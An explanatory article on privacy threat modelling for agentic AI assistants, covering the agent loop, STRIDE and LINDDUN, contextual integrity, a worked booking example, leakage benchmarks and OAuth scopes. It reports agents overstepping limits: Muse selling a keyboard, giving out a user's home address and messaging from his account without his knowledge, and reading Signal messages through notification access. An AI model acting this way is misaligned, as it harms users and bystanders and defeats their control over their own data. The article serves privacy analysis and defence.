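# Privacy threat modelling for AI assistants that act on a user's behalf

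## Agentic assistants and how privacy threat modelling works

An agentic assistant is software built on a language model that reads a user's data and calls tools to carry out multi-step tasks for them. For example, an assistant asked to dispute a phone bill might search the user's mailbox for the contract, open the phone company's website, write a complaint and add a reminder to the calendar. Privacy threat modelling uses a description of such a system to work out how its handling of personal data could harm people, ideally while the design can still change. Those at risk include the user and bystanders, who are people whose data the assistant handles although they are not its users, such as anyone who once emailed the user.

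### The agent loop

An ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agentic assistant runs the same kind of model in a loop. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe this loop in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research on such agents. The model works out what the goal requires, takes one action, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. The survey traces the pattern to ReAct, a framework that alternates written reasoning with actions on an outside environment.

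Suppose a user tells an assistant that her goal is to have lunch somewhere quiet with her friend Priya next week. The model writes a plan: check the calendar, look up which days Priya mentioned, choose a restaurant, book it, and tell Priya. For the first step, it produces a tool call, which is a request that the assistant sends to another program with data in its arguments. Here, the call requests next week's entries from the calendar. The software around the model appends the calendar's result to the text the model is working from, and the model produces the next step from all of that text. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another tool call.

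The accumulation matters a great deal for privacy. If next week's calendar entries include a job interview and a hospital scan, both remain in the text the model uses to write to a restaurant, because the basic loop has no step that removes them.

The loop also takes input from connectors and memory. A connector gives an assistant access to an account such as a mailbox, calendar or file store. Memory is whatever the assistant stores in one session and loads into a later one.

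Two consumer products brought this design to a wide public in autumn 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Users choose which apps to connect, and they can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also remembers details that a user mentioned only once, including facts about other people. In Meta's example, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending them invitations to a dinner party.

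OpenAI followed three weeks later with agents it calls dots. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. On December 2, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them.

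The invoice story shows that the goal at the top of the loop need not come from the user. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help. Riley notes that its connections are read-only during that time, which stops it from sending or changing anything unasked. This does less to limit what the dot reads, because no assigned task determines which emails are relevant.

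A chatbot's provider (the company that runs the assistant or the language model behind it) could enforce privacy at a single place by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this checkpoint. Before an agent produces any answer, personal data can leak through the queries it writes, the results it retrieves, the arguments of its tool calls, its messages to other agents and the notes it saves to memory. They add that as agents become more autonomous, more data stores need protection and users can watch a smaller part of them.

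### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modelling began in security and usually consists of answering four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by practitioners. MDN, a documentation site for web developers, has a guide called *Privacy threat modeling* that applies the same questions to personal data.

To answer "What are we working on?", analysts draw a data flow diagram, which shows the people, processes, data stores and data flows in a system. They add trust boundaries to mark where data passes to a party with different interests, rules or security. They then make an inventory of the personal information, recording where each kind enters, where it stays and for how long, who can see it, which outside parties receive it, and whether the system needs it.

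Asking "What can go wrong?" identifies the threats. MDN defines a privacy threat as an action or condition that can lead to harm, and groups harms by whether they affect a person's finances, reputation, solitude, autonomy or safety. Whether the resulting risk is acceptable depends partly on what the person knew and agreed to, since someone may knowingly accept monitoring in exchange for a service. This is already a problem for an assistant that reads mail, because the user's agreement covers only the user, and the mail includes messages from other people.

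A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by eliminating the threat (dropping the feature or the data), reducing it, or accepting it and recording that decision. Security teams can also transfer a risk to another company, but MDN warns that this often fails for privacy, because giving personal data to a processor does not necessarily transfer the risk and may create new ones. This warning applies to most of what an agentic assistant does, since nearly every useful step sends data to another company.

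"Did we do a good enough job?" rarely has a definite answer, so the guide recommends revisiting the threat model whenever the system gains a feature, a new kind of personal information or a new outside service. A website's developers decide when to make these changes, but an assistant's user can add an outside service at any time by connecting another app, and no engineer will have examined that combination. The provider's threat model therefore has to cover kinds of connection in advance, which is harder than covering a fixed list.

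### What a security model misses

Security engineers often answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist of six threats:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or using up resources that a service needs
- elevation of privilege, or letting someone do what they have no authorisation to do

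Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a summary table that follows a standard textbook, defines information disclosure as providing information to "someone not authorized to see it".

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a case from September 2026. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he did not know turned up outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, given out his home address and sent the buyer a message from his account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. He had assumed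 that Muse would still check with him.

STRIDE covers very little of what happened that evening. The buyer didn't break into anything, nobody tampered with a record, and the address was shared under a permission Robb had given. The "Yep, I'm here!" message is hard to classify as spoofing, because Robb had connected the account so that Muse could write to buyers from it.

The disclosure could fairly be called unauthorised, since Robb never agreed to this buyer at this hour. A STRIDE analysis would catch the case if someone had first written down a rule such as "the address goes only to a buyer whom the seller has accepted". But STRIDE does not help the analyst arrive at that rule. The analyst starts from a list of who may see what, and in Robb's case that list was wrong.

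NIST, the US standards institute, says information security concerns unauthorised behaviour within a system, while privacy is better described as concerning the processing of personal data that the system permits. *NIST Privacy Framework*, a slide presentation (Lefkovitz, 2020), shows the two kinds of risk as overlapping circles. Cybersecurity risks arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and privacy risks arise from data processing itself, including collecting, keeping, logging and using data exactly as intended. The overlap includes break-ins that expose personal data and prompt injection, in which the model follows text planted in an email or web page as if it were an instruction. An assistant needs both kinds of analysis, but a team that has done only the security analysis may mistakenly believe it has finished.

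### The seven LINDDUN types

LINDDUN is a checklist and procedure for the privacy side, from the Belgian university KU Leuven. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, call it one of the most established methods of its kind; several of them work at KU Leuven, and they have since applied it to an AI assistant. The name is an acronym of seven threat types. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* defines linking, for instance, as the ability to associate data or actions with an individual or group. For an email assistant the seven look like this:

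| Type | Meaning | Example from an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Associating data or actions with a person or group | The assistant matches pharmacy receipts in the mailbox to a weekly gap in the calendar, and a course of treatment becomes visible. |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | Asked to summarise an anonymous complaint, the assistant names the likely writer from details in other emails. |
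| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim or action to someone, who then cannot deny it | A permanent log shows that the user read a colleague's plea for help on Monday and ignored it. |
| Detecting | Working out someone's involvement from observation alone | A stranger asks about a clinic, and the automatic reply "I can't discuss those messages" reveals that there are some. |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing more personal data than necessary | A landlord asks for proof of income, and the assistant attaches a year of bank statements. |
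| Unawareness and unintervenability | People do not know about the processing or cannot influence it | The user's sister has no idea that software reads her emails, and no way to object. |
| Non-compliance | Processing that departs from law, standards or policy | The provider keeps copies of messages without ever having defined a purpose for them. |

PDP4E (2020), a European privacy engineering project, specified the non-compliance type and listed cases of it. These included an undefined purpose, as in the last row, and unlawful grounds for processing.

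Non-repudiation counts as a privacy threat, which surprises people who come from security because STRIDE treats repudiation as the threat. A security engineer wants a complete log so that nobody can deny what they did, but a privacy analyst worries that a person may never be able to escape that record. Muse shows its users an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, which safeguards someone in Robb's position but also records the user's dealings with other people in detail. Using both methods reveals this conflict but does not settle how long to keep the trail.

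According to Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance and are much less aware of other types of privacy threat. Neglecting linking seems especially serious for assistants. An assistant is useful because it connects data such as the user's mailbox, calendar and shopping history, so its provider cannot eliminate linking and has to decide which links to allow.

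### From diagram to list of threats

The analyst goes through the data flow diagram part by part, considering whether each of the seven threat types could occur there. Ten flows require seventy checks, most of them quick. Where a type looks possible, the analyst turns to its threat tree, which breaks the type down into more specific characteristics, the conditions that contribute to a threat. The output is a list of threats, each with its location in the diagram, its type and a short account of how the harm would happen.

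To book the lunch with Priya, the assistant sends a booking service a name, a time, a party size and a line of notes for the kitchen. If Priya once mentioned in an email that she is pregnant, the model may put that in the notes. An analyst would record this threat as data disclosure on the flow from assistant to booking service, because the notes field accepts free text and the model has Priya's email in its context. A second entry for the same flow would be unawareness, since Priya does not know that the booking service has received anything about her.

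Much of threat modelling is ruling threats out, and a good analysis gives its reasons. NIST's *Question 2*, part of a worked example, considers a step that sends a person's samples to a technician known to work on a particular disease. It keeps linking as a threat because the delivery could connect the person to the disease. It dismisses the other types because the samples must remain identifiable for the work, which makes detection unavoidable, the only disclosure is the one the workflow is meant to make, and the person has given informed consent. These reasons are sensible for that step but don't hold for the booking, since Priya consented to nothing and nobody needs to know about a pregnancy to reserve a table. Arguments that rule out threats in a consented medical workflow will often fail for an assistant, especially when the threats affect bystanders.

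Threat modelling depends on judgement. When Liao and colleagues analysed a chatbot for human resources departments, three threat modelling researchers drew up the list of threats and two industry practitioners then reviewed it. This was a reasonable precaution, because a different analyst might have kept or dropped different threats. AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, points out that threat modelling does not replace the impact assessment that European data protection law can require. It found drawbacks in using LINDDUN for such assessments and has proposed its own variant.

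A more basic difficulty is drawing the diagram itself. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that LINDDUN's designers did not have the architecture of generative AI in mind. In conventional software, a programmer decides what each component sends and where, so the diagram stays accurate until someone changes the code. In an agent loop, the model picks the next tool call while the task is running, so the analyst has to draw every flow that the connectors and tools make possible, including those nobody intends.

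### Contextual integrity

To call a disclosure excessive, an analyst needs a standard for what would have been proper. Access rights cannot provide one, as Robb found. The most developed attempt at such a standard is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and then in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She claims that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Lahjouji and Colaco write in their summary that secrecy alone does not decide whether a disclosure is acceptable.

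Nissenbaum describes any flow by five parameters:

1. the sender
2. the recipient
3. the subject, meaning the person the information is about
4. the type of information
5. the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, in return for something, or because the law demands it

A patient tells a doctor in confidence about a drinking problem. Most people would see nothing wrong if the doctor told a specialist who is treating the patient, even though the recipient has changed. Telling the patient's employer would be a serious breach, although the information is equally sensitive in both cases.

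The same analysis applies to Robb's address. The sender was his Marketplace account, the recipient was a buyer, the subject was Robb himself, and the type of information was a home address for a pickup. These four parameters were normal for a second-hand sale, and Robb had put the address on his profile for that purpose. The disclosure violated the fifth parameter, the transmission principle. A seller gives out an address after deciding to deal with a particular buyer, and for a time when he expects a visit. Muse shared the address without meeting these conditions, which the "always allow" setting had no place to record.

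Access rights typically have that gap. A permission usually specifies which data a program may access and what it may do with them. It rarely distinguishes between people whose data are in the same mailbox, and it almost never includes the terms on which they wrote. A user who lets an assistant read and send mail has technically permitted it to quote a friend's confidential message to a colleague. Contextual integrity gives an analyst grounds for calling that flow a threat and a practical way to look for others. The arrows on a data flow diagram already show a sender and a recipient, so the analyst adds the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle to each, then checks whether the flow still fits the norms of the context the information came from.

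The theory is weakest where norms have not formed. People broadly agree about doctors and employers, but reasonable people will probably disagree for a while about whether a friend's assistant may read one's emails to plan a dinner. Nissenbaum advises comparing a new practice with the established norms of its setting, then weighing any departure against the setting's purpose. Lahjouji and Colaco note that some researchers are trying to collect such norms from many people and write them as rules that software could check. Until such rules exist for email, the analyst has to supply the norm and should write it next to the threat so that others can dispute it.

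## How data moves when one task is delegated

Suppose Ruth runs a small architecture practice and Priya is her client, rather than the friend from the earlier lunch example. Ruth tells her assistant to find a time to meet Priya next week, book a restaurant and send Priya the agenda. The assistant has connectors to Ruth's mailbox, calendar and file store. It can also search the web, use a restaurant booking service and send email.

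Ruth's accounts hold a lot of information that has nothing to do with Priya. A recruiter has been writing to her about a job at a larger firm. Her friend Tom has told her that he is about to start chemotherapy. A stranger has emailed about a loft conversion, giving his address and phone number. Ruth has a cardiology appointment at St Anne's Hospital on Thursday at 11.30.

### The diagram

The data flow diagram has Ruth at one end and Priya at the other, with the assistant in the middle. Around the assistant are Ruth's three accounts, the language model, a search engine, a booking service, and the assistant's own logs and memory. These are the flows, roughly in order:

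| Step | Flow | Data that passes | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth to the assistant | Her request | Ruth to the provider |
| 2 | Mailbox, calendar and file store to the assistant | Search results, in full | The companies that host her accounts to the provider |
| 3 | Assistant to the language model, repeatedly | The request and everything collected so far | None if one provider runs both, otherwise one provider to another |
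| 4 | Assistant to the search engine | Queries about restaurants | Provider to the search company |
| 5 | Assistant to the booking service | Name, phone number, time, party size, notes | Provider to the booking company, then to the restaurant |
| 6 | Assistant to Priya | Email, invitation and agenda | Provider to Priya and the company that runs her mail |
| 7 | Assistant to its logs and memory | A record of each step, and any facts saved for later | None at first, but the copies outlast the task |

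Ruth sees step 1, probably step 6, and a closing message saying that everything is arranged. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes calls to internet services as "de facto partial outputs". These calls carry personal data out of the system, but they are not addressed to the user, who may never notice them.

Real assistants can have more boundaries than this. Liao and colleagues analysed an assistant in which an agent on the user's phone or laptop operates apps directly and connects to other agents in the cloud, which adds a boundary at the edge of the device. Of the 98 threats they listed for that system, only nine depended on threat characteristics they had added to LINDDUN for generative AI, so older privacy engineering covers most of the threats in a diagram like Ruth's.

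### What the assistant reads

Ruth didn't say which emails matter, so the assistant searches the past month's mail for "Priya", "meet" and "lunch". It gets back 40 messages from 23 people. The recruiter, Tom and the stranger are among them because each suggested meeting. Three messages, all from Priya, help with the task: one lists the days she is free, one mentions where her office is, and one has points for the agenda.

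The calendar connector returns next week's entries with their titles, places and notes, although the assistant needs only the times to find a gap. The agenda is one page of a project file in the file store, and that file also contains Ruth's fee calculations and a note that Priya's employer pays late.

| Source | What the assistant reads | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 40 messages from 23 people | 3 messages from one person |
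| Calendar | 14 entries with titles, places and notes | The start and end times of the 14 entries |
| File store | 4 documents, 31 pages in all | 1 page |

None of this breaks an access rule, because Ruth's permission scope covers all three accounts. The right-hand column involves some judgement. If Ruth were very busy, for example, the assistant might need the titles to work out which entries she could move.

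The AEPD recommends starting an analysis by picturing an office assistant or a travel agency doing the same work. A human secretary looking for Priya's dates would also scroll past Tom's news, and few people would call that a privacy violation. But the secretary would open the three useful messages and leave the rest where they were. Ruth's assistant has copied all 40 to its provider before the model has identified the useful ones. Because the agent loop removes nothing, the model processes Tom's message again when it chooses a restaurant and again when it writes to Priya.

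*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) traces such excess to its origin. It divides a task into the user's instruction, the agent's queries to tools, the tools' responses and the output to a recipient, then checks each flow against the five parameters of contextual integrity. In one scenario, a user, Emma, asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The tools return the manager's contact details, but also fertility appointments and emails about IVF. Across the scenarios, most violations arose in the instruction or in the tools' responses, before the agent had written to anyone. This suggests restricting Ruth's calendar connector. If it returned only busy times, the cardiology appointment would never enter the model's text.

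### Leaks before the final message

Lahjouji and Colaco use the term intermediate-step leakage for sensitive data that escapes before the agent gives its answer. Someone with access to a search query, a tool call or the model's written reasoning can read the data even if the answer doesn't include it.

**Search queries.** The assistant first considers lunch on Thursday, after Ruth's appointment. It searches for restaurants near St Anne's Hospital, then for the walking time from the cardiology department to Priya's street, then for quiet places with a table at 1.30. It later settles on Wednesday, but the search company already has the queries. From those alone, someone could guess that the user or her guest will be at a heart clinic on Thursday.

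In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's sequence of web queries reveals. They wrote 1,001 research tasks that chain together questions about company documents and public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to reconstruct private facts. In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's online traffic growth in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Together, the queries reveal the company's growth rate, though no single query does. One small model leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks before the researchers trained it to avoid doing so. Training it only to succeed at the research increased the leakage.

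Those tasks were designed to provoke leakage, so the 34% figure is not an estimate for restaurant searches. The same mechanism applies to Ruth's assistant, though, because it also uses private facts to decide what to search for next.

**Tool arguments.** The booking service needs a name, a phone number, a time and a party size. The model may add that this is a business lunch with Priya and name her employer, because those details seem helpful. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measured how often this happens on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near the user's doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary personal item. In the best case, with a prompt asking for privacy, more than a third still did. The sample is small, and the personal details were in the user's own request, which is a simpler situation than one where the model can draw on a whole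 mailbox.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) suggests that details travel so far because models tend to treat a fact from anywhere in a workflow as available to every later step, instead of selecting at each step only what the current tool and purpose require. In a healthcare case, a model copied clinical and payment facts into an administrative handoff. An agent can do this and still finish the job correctly, so a high success rate does not show that the data went only where it should.

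**Scratchpads and logs.** A scratchpad is text in which the model works out what to do next. The scratchpad for Ruth's task might read: "Thursday is possible after cardiology. Tom starts chemotherapy on Friday, so keep Friday free." No email or calendar entry combined these details, so the model has created new sensitive text as well as copying existing text.

If the software logs each step, the log includes the scratchpad, the queries and the tool results. AEPD calls logs a "shadow memory", separate from the memory the assistant uses to do its work. Like Muse's audit trail, logs can protect people, but they also gather data from unrelated tasks in one place, particularly at the language model, which receives the prompts for all of those tasks. Deleting Tom's email from the mailbox would not remove his diagnosis from such a log.

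### The message to Priya

The email in step 6 is a more familiar kind of disclosure, and Ruth may have a chance to read it first. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) distinguishes three ways it can still go wrong. The agent may state a protected fact or give more detail than the task requires, as in "Ruth has cardiology on Thursday". It may put an acceptable fact where too many people can read it, such as in a calendar description or a group thread. Or it may leave out a protected fact but include enough context for the recipient to work it out. "Ruth will be at St Anne's until one" could be enough for Priya if she knows what the hospital specialises in.

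Attaching the agenda carries a different risk. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define over-exposed data with a formula:

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{total}$ is everything the assistant retrieved, and $D_{trans}$ is the part that reached the outside party. $D_{int}$ is what the user explicitly meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else the task would fail without. The over-exposed data, $D_{OE}$, is everything in $D_{trans}$ that is in neither $D_{int}$ nor $D_{nec}$. Ruth meant to send one page, so if the assistant attaches the whole project file, $D_{OE}$ contains the fee calculations and the remark about late payment.

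Lin and colleagues tested five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, for over-sharing. They generated prompts that would lead an agent to read from one tool and send to another, and 2,337 tests followed the intended path. In 759 of them, or 32%, the agent sent over-exposed data. Within those runs, about 80% of the transmitted fields were neither requested nor necessary. The prompts targeted risky combinations of tools, so an ordinary user would probably see a different rate. The 80% figure suggests that when agents over-share, they often pass on most of a record rather than one stray detail.

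### Six data surfaces

Ruth's three accounts are only some of the places where an assistant can hold or expose data. Lahjouji and Colaco sort these places into six data surfaces, by who can access them and how their data tends to leak. For each surface, they name a sensitive unit, the smallest thing whose disclosure would violate privacy.

| Surface | Sensitive unit | In Ruth's task |
|---|---|---|
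| Databases and warehouses | Rows, columns, query results and the schema (the names and structure of the tables) | None, unless she connects her client database |
| Tabular and file data | Records, fields and document contents | The project file with the agenda |
| Retrieval collections and vector stores | Passages, their numerical encodings and the scores that rank them | An index of her mail, if the provider builds one for searching by meaning |
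| Tools and external services | Arguments, responses and side effects | The restaurant search, the booking and the email to Priya |
| Agent memory | Stored facts, past results and user history | A saved note about where Priya likes to eat |
| Communication between agents | Messages and shared context | A handoff, if a separate agent looks for the restaurant |

A mailbox belongs in more than one row because the assistant reaches it through a tool, may search it through an index, and may save what it finds to memory. Each route leaks data differently. An attacker can turn an index's numerical encodings back into text and can use its ranking scores to learn that a particular document exists. The mail is therefore still exposed if a provider protects the mailbox connector but not the index.

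A database can restrict access to particular rows and columns, but a file usually has no such rules, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. This exposed Ruth's fee calculations, which were in the same document as the agenda.

### Why filtering the final answer fails

At the end of the task, the assistant tells Ruth that she is meeting Priya on Wednesday at 12.30 and that the agenda is on its way. A privacy filter would correctly allow this message. But by then, the search company has the queries about the cardiology department and the provider has Tom's diagnosis.

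Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why a filter on the final answer is not enough for agents. First, data can leak in intermediate steps, as in Ruth's searches. Second, an agent draws on several sources at once, each of which exposes data in its own way. Third, it keeps state between sessions, so a fact saved today can turn up in another task next month even if today's closing message is harmless. Fourth, its delegated authority is often broader than the task requires, so one misdirected step can reach Ruth's entire mailbox. Fifth, an agent that withholds more becomes less useful.

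A provider can't put a strict filter on every flow, because the assistant has to share some personal data to do its task. If it removed all names, phone numbers and places from its tool calls, it couldn't book a table. This last reason is the weakest argument against output filters in particular, since a chatbot's filter faces the same trade-off.

Filtering the final answer would do more good if that meant the email to Priya rather than the report to Ruth, because Priya is the one who should not learn about the cardiology appointment. An approval prompt before the email is sent can also help, but it comes after the searches and doesn't affect the copies in the log.

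### How much leaks along the way

Ruth's assistant closely resembles the one Ngong and colleagues tested, which had access to Emma's email, calendar, contacts and files. They ran 62 scenarios on seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the model, the final output leaked information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but when they checked every flow, they found at least one violation in 82% to 94% of scenarios.

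The size of that gap depends partly on the method. A language model judged each flow, and simple keyword matching gave lower figures, such as 53% instead of 82% for GPT-5. The researchers also placed sensitive items where a careless agent would come across them. A run can fail even if the agent never repeats what it received, because a tool's excessive response counts as a violation.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is the source of the comparison between internal channels and final output that Lahjouji and Colaco cite. Its 1,000 scenarios, written for the study, covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. Two experts in each area rated how necessary each field was, and their agreement was substantial but not perfect. Each scenario ran twice on each of five models, once with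 a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run leaked through a channel if a field that the task did not require appeared there, either word for word or paraphrased.

| Where the data appeared | Share of runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
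| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased total exposure. In 2,076 two-agent runs, the output was clean but an internal channel leaked. These make up 41.7% of all runs, not 41.7% of violations as the paper states, and about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. Checking only the output would therefore miss a larger share of leaking runs than the paper's headline figure suggests.

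Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and messages between agents still leaked in 69.3% of those runs, so attackers do not explain the result. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attackers, found rates of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3% figure already excludes runs with attackers. The true rate is therefore uncertain, and all five models date from 2024. The finding that models leak more between agents than in their final output is more reliable, since it held for every model.

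A single assistant like Ruth's may have no second agent to talk to, so a side experiment by El Yagoubi and colleagues is more relevant to her. They ran 100 scenarios per model and checked what agents sent to external tools and what ended up in system logs. Agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the logs generally contained more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% for tools and 85% for logs, so the model sometimes wrote a sensitive fact in its reasoning without sending it to a tool.

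On a separate set of scenarios without attackers, an output filter reduced leakage in the final output from 48% to 1%. Leakage in the internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter was not applied to them.

The seriousness of these internal leaks depends on where the analyst draws the trust boundary. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that over-sharing between trusted agents breaks the rule of using no more data than necessary and raises the risk of a breach, but is not itself a breach. Lin and colleagues put the user and any component that works exclusively for the user inside one boundary, and count data as over-exposed only if it reaches someone outside. By that standard, Tom's diagnosis in the model's working text would not count. Ruth's diagram has a boundary between her and the provider because the provider may keep logs for its own purposes, and because Tom wrote to Ruth, not to the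 company that runs her assistant.

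## What the assistant is permitted to read and do

Tom's diagnosis reached Ruth's provider because of a permission she gave long before she planned lunch with Priya. When she connected her mailbox, she let the assistant read every current and future message in it. The permission scope, which is the set of data and actions covered by a grant of access, was the whole account.

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in a 1975 paper, a program should hold only the access its current task needs. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to agents. They write that if an agent needs an extra right for one action, it should lose that right as soon as the action is complete. Few of the permissions that people give assistants today work this way.

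### From consent screen to token

Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over the password. When Ruth clicks "Connect Gmail", her assistant's provider sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it is requesting, called scopes. Google signs her in and shows a consent screen that names the app and describes each scope in a sentence. If she agrees, Google sends the browser back with a one-time code, and the provider's server exchanges that code for an access token.

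The access token is a long string of characters that the assistant attaches to each request for Ruth's mail. Google's access tokens expire after about an hour, but the provider usually also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving Ruth. An assistant needs a refresh token to keep working overnight. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, so an assistant used daily can keep its access for years.

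Zhang and colleagues also call for complete mediation, or checking every access, not just the first. OAuth does this in a narrow sense, because Google checks the token on every request. But the check only compares the request with a scope Ruth approved months ago. Google has no information about the assistant's current task, so searches for "Priya" and "chemotherapy" both pass.

### The smallest scope on offer

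For Ruth's lunch, the assistant needs five kinds of access. The table shows the narrowest suitable scopes that Google offers and their equivalents in Graph, Microsoft's interface for outside apps.

| What the task needs | Google | Microsoft Graph | What the scope also covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three emails from Priya | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` | Every message and attachment in the mailbox |
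| Find a free time next week | `calendar.freebusy` | `Calendars.ReadBasic` | Google: busy times on any date. Microsoft: titles and places of events as well |
| Add the lunch | `calendar.events.owned` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Reading, changing and deleting other events |
| Read the agenda | `drive.file` | `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` | The rest of the chosen file |
| Email Priya | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` | Emails to anyone, at any time |

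The gap is widest for reading mail. Neither Google nor Microsoft has a scope that limits an app to one sender's messages or to the past month's. Google's `gmail.metadata` reveals subject lines and addresses but not the text of messages, and an app that holds only this scope can't use Gmail's search. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadBasic` also leaves out the body. Neither scope would let the assistant read Priya's free days, which she wrote in the body of an email.

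Google's free/busy calendar scope would hide the cardiology appointment, but the assistant also has to add the lunch, and the scope for adding events lets it read existing ones too. The companies chose this design, though nothing technical requires it. Tsai (2023), a Mac developer, quotes Apple's announcement of an add-only calendar permission, which lets a Mac app create events without seeing existing ones. With a permission like that and the free/busy scope, an assistant could do all of Ruth's calendar work without reading any event titles.

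The file scopes come closest to least privilege, but somebody has to select the file first. An assistant with only `drive.file` can't search Ruth's existing documents for the agenda. A scope for particular emails would have the same problem. The user would have to find the right message first, and people use assistants partly to avoid doing that.

Google classifies the scopes that let an app read mail as restricted, and it reviews apps that request them. This review can keep out careless developers, but it covers the app rather than each task, so it can't establish whether an assistant needs to read email for a particular task, such as arranging a lunch.

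### Full disk access, screen control and a logged-in browser

Some assistants avoid scopes altogether by running on the user's own computer. On a Mac, apps ordinarily need consent to open files in places such as Documents, Downloads and the Desktop, according to Apple's security guide. An app with Full Disk Access largely bypasses these controls and can also read stored mail, messages and browsing history. The permission exists so that backup programs can copy everything.

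A command-line tool can also inherit this access from the app that launched it, as the Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains. Many people give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the app for typing commands, because they are tired of consent prompts. An agent they later start from Terminal may then be able to read their mail, even though they never decided to give that agent access.

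Screen control is broader still. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that one setting in macOS 27.2 covered viewing and sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. An assistant with this access can use any program the user can, including those whose makers never offered a connector.

Encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but an assistant that can read notifications or the screen can read them when they are displayed. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters on internal posts by Meta employees, some of whom worried that Muse was exposing private data. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague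 found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. Reuters then reproduced the Signal access with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read the messages through the notification permission on an Android phone, and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

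An assistant that uses a logged-in browser has similarly broad access. After a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies her on every later page. The website generally can't tell whether she or her assistant is clicking. There are no scopes to restrict, so an assistant that signs in to a shop to check a delivery date can usually also see past orders, change the address and buy things with a saved card.

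Because of these routes, the list of connectors does not cover everything the assistant can read. A user might decline to connect Messages and still expose its contents through the disk, the screen or notifications.

### The dispute over a columnist's messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied this and, according to Grantham-Philips, said the feature is "entirely opt-in" because a user must turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector within Muse. Aten said he had turned on neither.

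The Mac developer Manton Reece tested part of this claim by adding code to his own app that tried to open the Messages database (*Muse privacy and trust*, 2026). Like Muse, his app runs outside Apple's sandbox, a set of restrictions on what an app can reach. macOS blocked the attempt. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, and macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

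Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reviews the rest of the record and finds Aten's account confusing. Aten wrote that he had declined to connect Messages and later found the connector switched on. A follow-up column implies that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

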